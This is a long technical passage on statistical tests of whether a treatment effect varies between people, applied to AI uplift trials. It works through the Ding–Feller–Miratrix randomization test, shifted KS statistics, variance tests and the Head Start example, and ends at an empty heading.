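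Researchers who ask whether effects vary in a pass/fail trial usually want to know whether the success rate rises equally for different kinds of people. The answer again depends on the scale. Suppose the AI raises the success rate from 50% to 80% among novices and from 80% to 94% among experts. Novices gain 30 percentage points and experts 14. But the odds of success, meaning the number of successes per failure, rise from 1 to 4 for novices and from 4 to about 16 for experts, so they quadruple in both groups. *Comparing methods to assess treatment effect heterogeneity in general parametric regression models* (2025) uses a similar example from guidance by the FDA, the American drug regulator. It helps to report each group's success rates, since readers can calculate any of these measures from them.

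Scores with many zeros fall between the two cases. Ding and colleagues describe a welfare experiment in Connecticut in which about half the sample earned nothing. They call a constant effect nonsensical here, because it would mean that the reform changed everyone's earnings by the same dollar amount, even for people without a job. Their randomization test still gives valid p-values for such data, but the hypothesis it tests would interest nobody.

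In an uplift trial, many volunteers may score 0 because they fail to produce a usable plan. If half the control arm scores 0 and the AI adds exactly 12 points to everyone, then half the AI arm should score exactly 12 and nobody should score less, so a single zero in the AI arm would rule out that constant effect. It is more informative to test whether the AI changes the share of people who score above 0, and then to compare the spread of scores among those who do. The second comparison needs care because the AI may raise weaker people above 0, which would make the positive scorers in the two arms no longer comparable.

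### Luck on the day

A person's score depends partly on stable skill and partly on luck, such as how well she slept or whether her first idea happened to be good. *An appraisal of the SDIR as an estimate of true individual differences* (Bonafiglia, Brennan and colleagues, 2019) makes this distinction for exercise trials, where each observed value combines a person's true value with random error from the equipment, the experimenter and day-to-day variation.

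Suppose skill has an SD of 12 points and luck an SD of 9. If they are unrelated, their variances add to 144 + 81 = 225, so control scores have an SD of 15. Now suppose the AI adds 12 points to everyone's expected score and also halves the effect of luck, perhaps because it catches careless slips. The luck variance falls to 20.25, the total variance to 164.25, and the SD to 12.8. The ratio of the treatment SD to the control SD is then 0.85, even though everyone's expected gain is the same.

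Whether this is effect variation depends on the definition. *Assumption-Lean Differential Variance Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Detection* (Boileau, Zaki and colleagues, 2025) considers the constant-effect hypothesis too strict, because two equivalent treatments violate it if a person's luck differs between them. The paper proposes a looser standard, second-moment homogeneity, which requires the average outcome to rise by the same amount whatever a person's measured characteristics, and the remaining, unexplained variation to have the same average variance in both arms. The table compares an AI that halves the size of luck with one that leaves luck as large as before but unrelated to the luck the same person would have had without the AI.

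| What "no variation" means | New luck, same size | AI halves luck |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has the same Y(1) − Y(0) | False | False |
| The two distributions are a shift apart | True | False |
| Second-moment homogeneity | True | False |
| Everyone has the same expected gain | True | True |

A variance comparison can detect the halved luck but not the new luck of the same size. The new luck is the harmless kind of hidden variation described earlier. Boileau and colleagues attribute any difference in unexplained variance to characteristics that change the effect but weren't measured properly. This describes the halved luck only loosely, because the AI helps people more on their bad days, and a bad day isn't a characteristic that could be used to pick out who will benefit.

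They also argue, more convincingly, that someone choosing between two treatments with the same expected benefit may reasonably care which one is less variable. In an uplift trial, the less variable option may also be less dangerous. In the earlier example of plans that must score 80 to work, cutting the AI arm's SD from 15 to 12.8 would lower the number of people who reach 80 from 31 in 1,000 to about 14. An AI that made results more erratic, for instance by sometimes giving confident but wrong instructions, would increase the number of both very low and very high scores.

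*Within-individual design for assessing true individual responses in resistance training-induced muscle hypertrophy* explains that researchers who use the two arms' SDs to estimate true differences in response have to assume that random error, or luck, is similar in both arms. An uplift trial can test this assumption by giving every participant two comparable tasks under the same condition. In the example, scores on the two tasks would correlate at 144/225 = 0.64 in the control arm and 144/164.25 = 0.88 in the AI arm. Multiplying each arm's variance by its correlation gives a skill variance of 144 in both, so the whole difference in variance comes from luck. *Interindividual Variability in Functional Food Clinical Trials* similarly recommends repeated measurements and models that separate variation between people from variation within them.

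### Dropout and unequal use

Random assignment makes the arms comparable at the start, but participants can drop out later. In six exercise trials, Bonafiglia and colleagues found that 12.8% of control participants dropped out because they were unhappy with their assignment, compared with 3.4% of exercise participants. Volunteers who came to try an AI but were assigned to the arm without one might well do the same.

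Suppose the AI adds exactly 12 points to everyone's score, scores follow a bell curve with an SD of 10, and the people who leave are those who would have scored lowest. At these dropout rates, the SD falls to 8.2 in the control arm and 9.2 in the AI arm, which gives an SD ratio of 1.13 and an estimated average gain of 10.4 points. This is close to a worst case, because people who leave for reasons unrelated to their scores don't change the spread.

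Mills and colleagues checked for this in the psychotherapy trial, where 210 of 297 patients completed the follow-up. They compared the variance of pre-treatment depression scores between arms, first for all patients and then for only those who completed the follow-up, and found no difference either time. An uplift trial could do the same with a short knowledge test at the beginning. The check can't detect dropout caused by something during the task, such as frustration with a chatbot. For that, researchers need to report how many people left each arm and when, and collect unfinished work instead of discarding it.

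Some people may stay in the trial but not use the AI. Suppose the AI adds 24 points for anyone who uses it, but half the AI arm ignores it. The average effect is 12 points. If use is unrelated to skill, the variance rises from 100 to 100 + 12² = 244, and the SD from 10 to 15.6. This is true variation in the effect of access, which is what the trial assigns, because access is worth 24 points to some people and nothing to others. It doesn't mean that the AI helps some users more than others. Chat logs can show whether the AI arm contains a cluster of low scorers who sent few messages, but they can't prove that not using the AI caused the low scores, because people who choose to use a chatbot may differ from those who don't in other ways. Logs can also reveal secret AI use in the control arm, which would increase the spread of control scores and make the SD ratio smaller.

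### Graders and sessions

Mills and colleagues list therapist effects among the other possible explanations for unequal variances, and graders can also make variances unequal. Suppose one person marks all the control plans, while two people split the AI plans equally and one of them is 10 points more generous than the other. Compared with the average of the two graders' standards, half the AI plans then score 5 points too high and half score 5 points too low, which adds 25 to the variance. An SD of 10 becomes 11.2 even if the AI affects everyone the same way.

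Assigning plans to graders at random, without telling them which arm a plan came from, prevents this problem. Graders may still disagree more about one arm's plans, for instance if fluent AI prose makes errors harder to spot. Researchers can check this by having two graders independently mark a random sample of plans from each arm. If the two graders' errors are unrelated, half the variance of the difference between their marks in an arm estimates how much variance grading error adds to a single mark. Researchers can then subtract this estimate from that arm's variance in marks.

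Sessions can also create a difference in variance. If the AI arm works on several days and the control arm on one, a slow internet connection on one of those days adds variation to the AI arm only. Researchers can avoid this by running both arms in every session, randomizing within sessions, and comparing the spread of scores around each arm's mean within the same session. A slow connection may still hurt people with a chatbot more than people without one, but that is real variation in the AI's effect from day to day.

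## The randomization test of Ding, Feller and Miratrix

If an uplift trial has avoided these problems and the two arms still differ in spread, the researchers need to know how often chance would produce such a difference under a constant effect. The p-value of 0.085 given earlier, for SDs of 10 and 15 in arms of twenty, is valid only if scores are normally distributed. Scores on a hard task often aren't, because many people do badly and a few do very well. Ding and colleagues show that the standard test of the variance ratio is highly sensitive to non-normality, even in very large trials.

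Ding, Feller and Miratrix's test makes no assumption about the shape of the score distribution. The trial's researchers assigned participants to arms at random, so they know which other assignments could have happened. If they also knew what each participant would have scored in the other arm, they could calculate the trial's result under each of those assignments and see whether the actual result is unusual. The idea comes from Ronald Fisher, who in 1935 described randomization as the basis for this kind of inference.

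### Filling in the missing scores

A trial with three volunteers in each arm is small enough to check by hand. Suppose the control scores are 4, 5 and 6, and the AI scores are 5, 10 and 15. The means are 5 and 10, so the estimated average effect is 5 points. If we divide by one less than the number of scores this time, the variances are 1 and 25, so the variance ratio is 25.

The constant-effect hypothesis doesn't specify τ, the gain that everyone shares, so the test starts by assuming a value, here 5. We can then fill in every missing score (in italics), because a participant in the control arm would have scored τ more with the AI, and a participant in the AI arm would have scored τ less without it.

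| Participant | Actual arm | Without AI, Y(0) | With AI, Y(1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Control | 4 | *9* |
| 2 | Control | 5 | *10* |
| 3 | Control | 6 | *11* |
| 4 | AI | *0* | 5 |
| 5 | AI | *5* | 10 |
| 6 | AI | *10* | 15 |

In both the preprint and the 2016 journal article, Ding and colleagues mistakenly print a minus sign instead of a plus in the formula for the score a control participant would have had with the AI. The hypothesis they state just before it requires a plus.

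A hypothesis is sharp if it determines every missing score. "The effect is 5 points for everyone" is sharp, but "the effect is constant" is not.

### Counting the assignments

There are 20 ways to choose three of six people for the AI arm. For each, the completed table gives the scores the trial would have recorded, and we can recompute the variance ratio from them. For instance, if participants 2, 4 and 6 had received the AI, they would have scored 10, 5 and 15, while participants 1, 3 and 5 would have scored 4, 6 and 5 without it. The ratio would again have been 25.

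Four of the 20 assignments give a ratio of 25 or more:

| Participants given the AI | AI scores | Control scores | Variance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5, 6 (actual) | 5, 10, 15 | 4, 5, 6 | 25 |
| 2, 4, 6 | 10, 5, 15 | 4, 6, 5 | 25 |
| 1, 4, 6 | 9, 5, 15 | 5, 6, 5 | 76 |
| 3, 4, 6 | 11, 5, 15 | 4, 5, 5 | 76 |

The p-value is the share of assignments whose statistic is at least as large as the one observed, which here is 4/20, or 0.20. (The preprint has this inequality the wrong way round.) If everyone really gains 5 points, the table is correct and the actual assignment was equally likely to be any of the 20. The chance of getting one of the four assignments with the largest statistics is then exactly 0.20, whatever the scores look like. This argument is enough to justify the test for any statistic, including ones with no known theory behind them.

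This p-value is one-sided because it counts only assignments in which the AI arm is much more spread out. An AI can also narrow the spread. Four more assignments give a ratio of 1/25 or less, so the two-sided p-value is 0.40. The standard F test, which assumes the scores follow a bell curve, gives a one-sided p-value of 0.04 for the same six scores.

With three people in each arm, no one-sided p-value can be below 1/20, even if the actual assignment gives the most extreme statistic. In a larger trial, forty volunteers can be split into two arms of twenty in about 138 billion ways, which is too many to check, so researchers calculate the p-value from a random sample of a few thousand assignments.

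The sampled assignments have to follow the same rules as the real one. If the researchers randomized within sessions or matched pairs, they should reshuffle assignments only within those sessions or pairs. This makes the test easy to adapt to complicated designs.

### Another assumed effect, another p-value

If we assume an effect of 4 points instead, the three AI participants would have scored 1, 6 and 11 without the AI. The actual assignment still has a ratio of 25, but the ratios for the other assignments change. For example, putting participants 2, 4 and 6 in the AI arm gives a ratio of only 19. Three assignments now have ratios of 25 or more, so the p-value falls to 0.15. With an assumed effect of 2.5 points, only the actual assignment reaches 25, and the p-value is 0.05.

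So the test's result depends on the average effect, which is unknown and isn't what the test is meant to examine. Statisticians call such a quantity a nuisance parameter. The average effect is one here, even though estimating it is usually the main purpose of a trial.

### The shifted KS statistic

The variance ratio is only one possible statistic. Ding and colleagues mostly use one that compares the whole distributions, because a treatment can change the shape of the scores without changing their variance. They start from the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, which is the largest vertical gap between two cumulative distributions. On its own it would pick up the average effect too, so they first subtract the estimated average effect, τ̂, from the AI scores. The shifted KS statistic is

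t = the maximum over y of |F̂₀(y) − F̂₁(y + τ̂)|,

where F̂₀ and F̂₁ are the cumulative distributions of the scores actually observed in each arm.

In the example, subtracting 5 from the AI scores gives 0, 5 and 10, to compare with the control scores of 4, 5 and 6. Between 0 and 4, the AI curve is at 1/3, because one of the three AI scores is 0, and the control curve is still at 0. The curves meet at 4 and stay together until 6, where the control curve reaches 1 and the AI curve remains at 2/3, so the largest gap is 1/3.

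With an assumed effect of 5, the p-value for this statistic is 1. Each arm has three people, so the curves rise in steps of 1/3. None of the 20 assignments makes the aligned curves identical, so every assignment gives a gap of at least 1/3, which is the observed gap. By this measure, the data that gave a variance ratio of 25 contain no evidence of treatment effect variation.

The contrast is extreme because the example has only six people, but it reflects a real difference between the two statistics. Moving the AI arm's lowest and highest scores further out by equal amounts would raise the variance ratio without limit and leave the gap at 1/3. The shifted KS statistic depends on how many people score below each point, not on how far below they score, but it can detect differences in shape that leave the variances equal. Researchers should choose between the two statistics before seeing the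 scores, according to which kind of change they expect. If they picked the smaller p-value afterwards, they would reject a true constant effect too often.

### Why ordinary KS p-values fail

If researchers knew the true τ, they could skip the reassignments and look up the gap in the standard KS tables. Under the shift hypothesis, the AI scores minus τ come from the same distribution as the control scores. The tables then apply to any continuous distribution of scores, because stretching or squeezing the score axis moves both curves together and doesn't change the vertical gaps between them.

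This no longer holds when τ̂ replaces τ, because an error in τ̂ shifts the AI curve sideways. Where the curves are steep, even a small shift opens a large vertical gap, so the gaps that chance produces now depend on the shape of the score distribution. Ding and colleagues prove that the extra gap at any score is roughly the error in τ̂ times the density of scores there. Econometricians call this the Durbin problem, after J. Durbin's 1973 work.

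Error in τ̂ does a lot of damage when, for example, the outcome is an exponentially distributed waiting time, with many values just above the minimum and a long tail of high ones. With fifty people in each arm, the standard error of τ̂ is 0.2 standard deviations of the outcome, so τ̂ is off by 0.4 or more in about one trial in twenty. An error of 0.4 makes one arm's aligned scores start 0.4 lower than the other's. Where the second arm's cumulative distribution curve leaves zero, the first arm's has typically reached 1 − e^(−0.4), or 0.33. In the KS tables, any gap above about 0.27 is significant at the 5% level, so a trial like this would often reject a constant effect merely because τ̂ was off. More participants don't help, because the error in τ̂ and the critical gap shrink at the same rate.

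When scores follow a bell curve, the tables are wrong in the other direction. Much of the gap between two random samples comes from one sample happening to score higher overall. Lining up the means removes that part, so the remaining gaps are much smaller than those the tables are based on. The test then almost never rejects, whether or not the effect is constant.

### Plugging in the estimate

The randomization test makes better use of τ̂. In what Ding and colleagues call the plug-in version, researchers fill in the table of missing scores with τ̂, as in the first example, and proceed as if it were the true effect. This version recalculates τ̂ for every reassignment, so the comparison gaps contain the same kind of alignment error as the observed gap. It also takes the shape of the distribution from the data.

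But any error in τ̂ carries over into the filled-in table. Ding and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated trial of 200 people, in which outcomes without treatment are exponentially distributed and treatment adds exactly 2 units to everyone's outcome. Because they knew the true effect, they could run the test with it, which gives a p-value of 0.16. Plugging in τ̂ instead gives 0.09.

A likely reason is that an error in τ̂ shifts the treated people's scores in the filled-in table. The true scores without treatment all start abruptly at the same minimum, but the treated people's filled-in scores start a little above or below it. Each reshuffled arm mixes these scores with the untreated people's, so its curve rises less steeply at the start. Errors in aligning the reshuffled arms therefore produce smaller gaps between their curves, which makes the observed gap look more unusual than it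 is.

### Taking the largest p-value

The safe course is to run the test for many assumed effects and keep the largest p-value. The p-value for the true effect is valid, and the largest p-value is at least as large because the true effect is one of those assumed. In the example with six people, the largest p-value is 0.20, which means that no assumed effect, however far from 5, makes more than four assignments as extreme as the actual one.

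Searching every possible effect has two drawbacks. There are infinitely many, and some absurd value that the data practically rule out could produce a large p-value and prevent a justified rejection. Ding and colleagues adopt a solution that the statisticians Berger and Boos published in 1994. It searches only a confidence interval for the average effect and adds a small penalty:

p = (the largest p-value for any τ in the interval) + γ,

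where γ is the probability that the interval misses the true effect. With a 99.9% interval, γ is 0.001.

Suppose the effect is constant and researchers reject that hypothesis when the final p-value is 0.05 or less. A false rejection can happen in two ways. The interval may miss the true effect, which has a probability of at most 0.001. If the interval contains the true effect, a rejection requires the p-value for that effect to be 0.049 or less, which has a probability of at most 0.049. The total probability of a false rejection is therefore at most 0.05.

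For the simulated trial of 200 people, the largest p-value in the interval is 0.17, barely above the 0.16 at the true effect. The p-values have a single peak, near the true effect. Ding and colleagues say that p-values from the shifted KS statistic typically fall or stay flat as the assumed effect moves away from the true one. When they do, searching a wide interval barely raises the largest p-value. Ding and colleagues have not proved that this always happens, and Berger and Boos warned that p-values for some statistics can rise near the ends of the interval.

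### How often each version rejects a constant effect

Ding and colleagues simulated 5,000 trials for each of several distributions to find the size of each version, which is how often it rejects a true hypothesis. Every simulated treatment added exactly 1 unit to everyone's outcome, so every rejection was a mistake, and a test at the 5% level should reject at most 5% of the time. The t distribution in the table (with 5 degrees of freedom) is symmetric like the normal distribution but produces extreme values more often. The log-normal is even more skewed than the exponential.

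| Percentage of trials rejected | Participants | Bell curve | t | Exponential | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard KS tables | 100 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.3 | 36.2 |
| | 1,000 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 21.4 | 44.7 |
| Plug-in randomization test | 100 | 4.5 | 5.4 | 11.3 | 15.1 |
| | 1,000 | 5.1 | 5.2 | 7.7 | 7.0 |
| Largest p-value in a 99.9% interval | 100 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| | 1,000 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 4.9 | 5.0 |

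With 5,000 trials per cell, these percentages have a standard error of about 0.3 points. The KS tables are too inaccurate to use here, and for skewed outcomes they get worse as the trial grows. The plug-in version works well for the two symmetric distributions, but with 100 participants it rejects two to three times as often as it should for the skewed ones. It improves with 1,000 participants, as τ̂ becomes more precise.

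The interval version's false positive rate never exceeds 5%, but in the bell-curve column it is only 1.9% with 100 participants. A test this conservative misses more real variation than it needs to.

Uplift trials are often smaller than the smallest trial in these simulations, and their outcomes are often skewed. Completion times usually have a long upper tail, and so do scores on tasks that most people fail. The plug-in version does worst under these conditions, so the interval version should be the default. The plug-in p-value is still a useful supplement, because if it is well above 0.05, the interval version will not reject either, since the estimate is one of the values in the interval.

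In all these simulations the effect was the same for each individual. Ding and colleagues also ran simulations, which they did not publish, where individual effects varied but the two distributions still differed only by a shift. They report that the test was generally valid in these too, though somewhat conservative.

### The interval in very small arms

The proof assumes that a 99.9% interval misses the true effect only once in a thousand trials. In practice, Ding and colleagues approximate the interval from the two arms' variances. The usual interval extends 3.29 standard errors on either side of the estimate. This multiplier comes from the bell curve and is too small when researchers estimate the standard error from only a few people.

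With twenty people in each arm and bell-curve scores, such an interval misses a constant effect about 0.2% of the time instead of 0.1%, which hardly matters. With three people in each arm, it misses about 3% of the time, which raises the upper limit on the false rejection rate from 5% to about 8%. Skewed scores make the approximation worse.

In principle, researchers can get an exact interval by running a separate randomization test on the difference in means for each assumed effect and keeping every value that the test doesn't reject at the 0.1% level. But with six people in each arm there are only 924 assignments, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/924, or 0.0022. The test then can't reject any value at the 0.1% level, and the interval includes every possible effect. A finite 99.9% interval requires at least seven people per arm. With fewer, researchers could use a 99% interval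 and accept a larger γ, although a trial of that size has little chance of detecting variation anyway.

### Running the test

The free R package *hettx* (Ding, Feller and colleagues, 2026) carries out the test. Its developers released version 1.0.1 in February 2026. According to the manual, *Fisherian and Neymanian Methods for Detecting and Measuring Treatment Effect Variation* (2026), the package by default uses the shifted KS statistic, sets γ to 0.0001, and tries 151 assumed effects with 500 reassignments.

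Five hundred reassignments are rather few for a final analysis. A true p-value of 0.05 could easily be estimated as anything from 0.03 to 0.07, depending on which assignments the computer draws. With 10,000 reassignments, the range narrows to about 0.046 to 0.054. The package can report this uncertainty along with the p-value. By default it also reassigns participants freely between arms, so researchers who randomized within sessions or pairs have to supply their own reassignment rule.

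### Adjusting for measured characteristics

Much of the spread in scores in an uplift trial comes from differences between participants that existed beforehand, such as laboratory experience, and these can hide variation in the effect. If researchers measured these differences before the trial, they can use a regression to predict each person's score, subtract the prediction from the actual score, and apply the test to these residuals. More accurate predictions remove more of the background variation, which makes a difference between the arms easier to detect.

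An incorrect regression can make the test less sensitive, but it won't make the test reject a true constant effect too often. The computer repeats the regression for every reassignment, so any distortion affects the observed statistic and the comparison values alike.

It matters whose scores are used to fit the regression. In the 2016 article, Ding and colleagues fitted one regression to both arms, allowing for an average difference between them but assuming that each characteristic has the same relationship to scores in both. This can hide the variation they were looking for. Suppose half the volunteers in each arm are experienced. Without the AI, experienced volunteers score 5 points above the control average and the others score 5 below. The AI adds 16 points for experienced volunteers and 8 for the others, so in the AI arm the two groups score 9 points above and 9 points below that arm's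 average.

A single regression on both arms gives a compromise of 7 points above and below. In the control arm, experienced volunteers have residuals of −2 and the others +2. In the AI arm, the signs are reversed. Apart from chance differences, half the residuals in each arm are +2 and half are −2, so the two distributions are identical and the test can't detect the variation in the treatment effect, even though the AI helps one group twice as much as the other.

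Fitting the regression to the control arm alone avoids this. The prediction is then 5 points above and below, the control residuals are zero apart from chance, and the AI residuals are +4 and −4. In *detect_idiosyncratic() Tutorial*, Bertling, Ding and colleagues show the same problem with simulated data in which two characteristics alter the effect. After a regression on both arms, the residual distributions are almost the same even though the effect varies. The package now fits the control arm alone by default, and its developers recommend this over the method in the article.

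In a small trial with, say, twenty control participants and several characteristics, the control-only regression partly fits chance variation in the control participants' scores. This makes their residuals too small, but not those of the AI arm. The reassignments reproduce this imbalance, so the p-value remains valid, but the imbalance adds noise. One or two characteristics that predict scores well, such as a pre-test on similar material, are probably better than a long list.

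### Testing for variation beyond named subgroups

Researchers may already expect the effect to differ between some groups. Then rejecting a constant effect tells them little, and the more useful question is whether the effect also varies within the groups. Ding and colleagues extend the test to answer it. The hypothesis becomes

Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0) = τₖ for every participant i in group k,

with a separate unknown effect for each group. For instance, every experienced volunteer might gain 16 points and every other volunteer 8.

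Researchers assume an effect for each group, fill in each person's missing score using their group's effect, and reassign people within groups, keeping the number in each arm fixed. To calculate the statistic, they can subtract from each score the average for that person's group and arm, pool the residuals across groups, and compare the AI arm with the control arm. Alternatively, they can calculate a shifted KS statistic for each group and average these, giving larger groups more weight. The second option is safer when the groups differ in the spread of their scores or in the share of people who got the treatment.

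There is now one nuisance parameter per group, so the search covers combinations of group effects. Ding and colleagues simulated a trial with groups of 75 and 375 people and exponential outcomes, where the effect differed between the groups but was constant within each. Their test correctly rejected a single constant effect, with a p-value below 0.005. When they tested for variation beyond the two groups, they correctly found no evidence of it. The largest p-value was 0.46, compared with 0.43 for the true pair of effects and 0.39 for the estimated pair.

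The same approach works for numerical characteristics. The hypothesis might be that each extra year of experience changes the effect by a fixed but unknown amount. A rejection means either that there is idiosyncratic variation, which the measured characteristics don't explain, or that the effect depends on those characteristics in a way the hypothesis doesn't allow, such as rising with experience but leveling off after two years.

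With many groups, there are too many combinations to test them all. Twenty candidate effects for each of five groups would make 3.2 million. The package instead draws 150 combinations by default from the region that the data support. These draws may miss the highest p-value, so the reported p-value could be slightly too low. Small trials also have too few people to divide into many groups. If forty volunteers fall into four equal groups, each group has about five people per arm, and the average effects are so uncertain that the test can hardly distinguish variation within groups from errors in the averages. A trial of that size can support about one split, chosen in advance.

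### The Head Start trial

Ding and colleagues applied the test to the national trial of Head Start, the preschool programme. The trial had found that offering families a place improved children's cognitive and social skills on average, and other researchers had argued that the effects varied in important ways. Ding and colleagues took scores on a widely used picture vocabulary test as their outcome. They analysed 2,238 children whose families were offered a place and 1,348 whose families were not. For the randomization test, they reassigned children only within their own Head Start centre, as the trial had done.

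| Hypothesis | Adjusted for characteristics | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Same effect for every child | No | 0.033 |
| Same effect for every child | Yes | 0.005 |
| Effect differs only by age | Yes | 0.005 |
| Effect differs only by age, by whether the child is learning two languages, and by whether early academic skills were in the bottom quarter | Yes | 0.003 |

Ding and colleagues adjusted for characteristics including each child's earlier test score, race, and mother's education. Removing this background variation considerably strengthened the evidence against a constant effect. Allowing the effect to differ between the named groups didn't weaken that evidence, so those groups do not account for the variation. The small differences among the last three p-values are within simulation error, because with 2,000 reassignments a p-value of 0.005 has a standard error of about 0.0016.

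The adjusted p-values come from the regression on both arms. The flaw in that regression is that it can conceal treatment effect variation, so the flaw is no reason to doubt the rejections.

Missing data is a more serious concern. For simplicity, Ding and colleagues included only children with complete records, and they acknowledge that this could cause problems they did not investigate. If families who missed out on a place were less likely to bring a struggling child back for testing, the test could reject because of unequal dropout, in the way described earlier, even if the programme had helped every child equally. The p-values of 0.003 to 0.005 do not account for this, because they assume that the children analysed differ only through chance assignment.

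The variation, if real, may come from differences in the care the children would otherwise have received, rather than from the same teaching helping some children more than others. The treatment in this trial was the offer of a place, and the children without one received different kinds of care. A child who would otherwise have attended a good preschool had less to gain than one who would have stayed at home. An uplift trial has the same complication when control participants can use the internet, since some of them are much better than others at finding what the chatbot would have told them.

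## Other tests of the same hypothesis

The randomization test works in small trials because it relies only on how the researchers assigned people to arms. Other tests of a constant effect are quicker, and some detect variation in the effect more often, but they depend on assumptions about the scores or on approximations that are more accurate in larger trials.

### Tests of the variance alone

The F test divides one arm's sample variance by the other's and compares the result with the F distribution. It gave the earlier p-value of 0.085 for SDs of 10 and 15 in arms of 20 participants. Researchers don't need to know the average effect, because it doesn't change the variances. If scores are normally distributed, the p-value is exact, and Ding and colleagues point out that no test of equal variances is more powerful.

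The trouble with other distributions is that a sample variance depends heavily on a few extreme scores. Kurtosis, κ, measures how common such scores are. It is the average fourth power of the distances from the mean, divided by the square of the variance, and it equals 3 for a bell curve. In a large sample of N people, the log of the sample variance itself has a variance of about (κ − 1)/N. The F test in effect assumes that κ is 3. In their supplement, Ding and colleagues estimate κ from the data instead:

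t = (log σ̂₁² − log σ̂₀²) / √[(κ̂₁ − 1)/N₁ + (κ̂₀ − 1)/N₀],

where σ̂², κ̂ and N are the sample variance, estimated kurtosis and number of people in each arm. If the true variances are equal and the true kurtosis is finite, t follows a standard bell curve in large trials, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

Correcting for kurtosis can change the result substantially. Exponential waiting times have a kurtosis of 9, which makes the standard error of the log variance ratio twice what the F test assumes. The F test then rejects a true constant effect about 33% of the time, even in a very large trial. When scores are spread evenly between two limits, the kurtosis is 1.8 and the F test rejects only 0.2% of the time. For two arms of 20 with SDs of 10 and 15, the corrected p-value is 0.07 if the estimated kurtosis is 3 in both arms, and 0.36 if it is 9.

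Small samples give poor estimates of kurtosis. With twenty people in an arm, the estimate can't exceed about 18, whatever the scores are, but the log-normal distribution in the earlier simulations has a kurtosis of 114. The corrected test can therefore still reject too often when scores are very skewed. Researchers can avoid this problem by using t as the statistic in a randomization test, which doesn't need the bell-curve approximation.

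The log SD ratio is nearly the same statistic with κ fixed at 3. Its standard error is about √[1/(2(N₁ − 1)) + 1/(2(N₀ − 1))], so readers can calculate both the ratio and its standard error from the SDs and arm sizes in a published report. This makes the ratio convenient for combining trials, but it depends on the outcomes being normally distributed as much as the F test does.

Levene's test takes each participant's distance from their own arm's mean, ignoring the sign, and compares the arms' average distances. Because it doesn't square the distances, extreme scores influence it less than they influence the F test. In the six-person example, the distances are 1, 0 and 1 in the control arm and 5, 0 and 5 in the AI arm. The p-value is 0.19, compared with 0.08 for a two-sided F test.

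The Brown–Forsythe test is Levene's test with distances measured from the median instead of the mean, which works better for skewed outcomes. A small error in the estimated mean changes the average distance unless half the outcomes lie on each side of the mean. For exponential outcomes, 63% lie below the mean, and the mean-based test rejects a true constant effect about 13% of the time even in large trials. Using the median avoids this problem because half the outcomes always lie on each side of it. Brown–Forsythe is probably the best of the quick variance tests for an uplift trial.

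The Glejser test fits a regression to the scores and checks whether the absolute sizes of the residuals differ between arms. If the regression includes only the treatment, this is the same calculation as the mean-based Levene test. In Mills and colleagues' psychotherapy trial, the Glejser statistic was 1.97, and its square matches the Levene statistic of 3.89 apart from rounding. They nonetheless list the Glejser test as assuming normal data and Levene's test as suitable for non-normal data. The advantage of the Glejser test is that the regression can include participants' characteristics.

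All the unadjusted tests gave p-values between 0.050 and 0.062 in that trial, although the depression scores were not normally distributed. When Mills and colleagues added patients' initial depression scores and a few other characteristics to the regression, the Glejser p-value rose to 0.42. This suggests that initial severity accounted for much of the difference in spread.

### Tests of the whole distribution

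Tests that compare the shapes of the arms' outcome distributions have to deal with the Durbin problem, the distortion caused by errors in the estimated average effect. Several do so without searching over possible average effects.

In 2005, Victor Chernozhukov and Iván Fernández-Val proposed a test based on quantiles, such as the median or 90th percentile of each arm. If treatment shifts every outcome by the same amount, the gap between the arms is the same at every quantile, so the test measures how far the gaps depart from the average effect. To estimate how large these departures could be by chance, researchers draw many small subsamples from the trial and repeat the calculation in each. They measure each subsample's departures relative to those in the full trial, so the results reflect chance even if the effect varies. They also re-estimate the average effect in each subsample, so the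 comparison accounts for the error in estimating it.

The recommended subsample size is 20 plus the fourth root of the number of participants. The theory requires subsamples to be a small share of the data, but this rule gives 23 people in a trial of 100 and 22 in a trial of 40. Ding and colleagues compared subsampling with their randomization test in simulated trials of 100 people, where the treated arm's SD was 50% larger than the control arm's. With normally distributed scores, subsampling rejected a constant effect in 39% of trials and the randomization test did so in 23%. With log-normal scores, the rejection rates were 6% for subsampling and 19% for the randomization test.

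Roger Koenker and Zhijie Xiao took another approach in 2002, using a transformation that Estate Khmaladze published in 1981. Pictured with cumulative distributions, the transformation moves along the aligned curves and, at each step, subtracts the change in the gap between them that an error in the estimated average effect would produce. The remainder is a martingale, a process whose past does not help to predict the direction of its next step. In large trials, it behaves the same way whatever the distribution of scores, so one table of critical values works for all outcomes. However, the subtraction depends on the density of scores and its slope, and researchers have to choose how much to smooth the data when estimating these. Lu and Song warn that this choice can affect the results in small samples.

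Chung and Olivares (2019), in *Non-Parametric Hypothesis Testing with a Nuisance Parameter*, apply the transformation to the gap between the cumulative curves, then get the p-value by reshuffling scores between arms. The test is exact in special cases, such as when researchers already know the average effect, and approximate otherwise. They applied it to field experiments on whether workers repay a gift with extra effort, and found evidence of varying effects where the average effect alone did not support the idea. They published the test in 2021, and a version for quantiles followed in 2025.

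*Testing for Idiosyncratic Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (Ramirez-Cuellar, 2023) removes the average effect by subtracting one participant's score from another's within the same arm. If the AI adds 12 points to everyone's score, the 12 points cancel out, so these differences have the same distribution in both arms. The test compares the two distributions using their characteristic functions, which here are the averages of cos(t(Y − Y′)) in each arm for many values of t, where Y and Y′ are the scores of two participants in the same arm.

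These averages are equal when one list of scores is a shifted copy of the other, but also when it is a mirror image. In the earlier example where the shapes alone ruled out a constant effect, the two lists are mirror images, so the differences between scores within each list have the same distribution and this test could not distinguish the lists. Something similar could happen in an uplift trial if most people fail without the AI and most succeed with it, because the long tail of scores would then move from the top to the bottom.

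In Ramirez-Cuellar's simulations, the test had higher power than subsampling or the randomization test, but little or none of this advantage came from avoiding the estimated average effect. A second version of the test first runs a separate regression in each arm to remove differences that measured characteristics predict. It then compares the residuals directly, so it can distinguish distributions that are mirror images of each other. In a microcredit experiment with 1,196 loan applicants in Bosnia and Herzegovina, this version found unexplained variation in the treatment's effect on several outcomes, including whether people took out a loan. The loan result is not very informative, because changing the rate of a yes/no outcome nearly always changes its spread.

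### The expectile test

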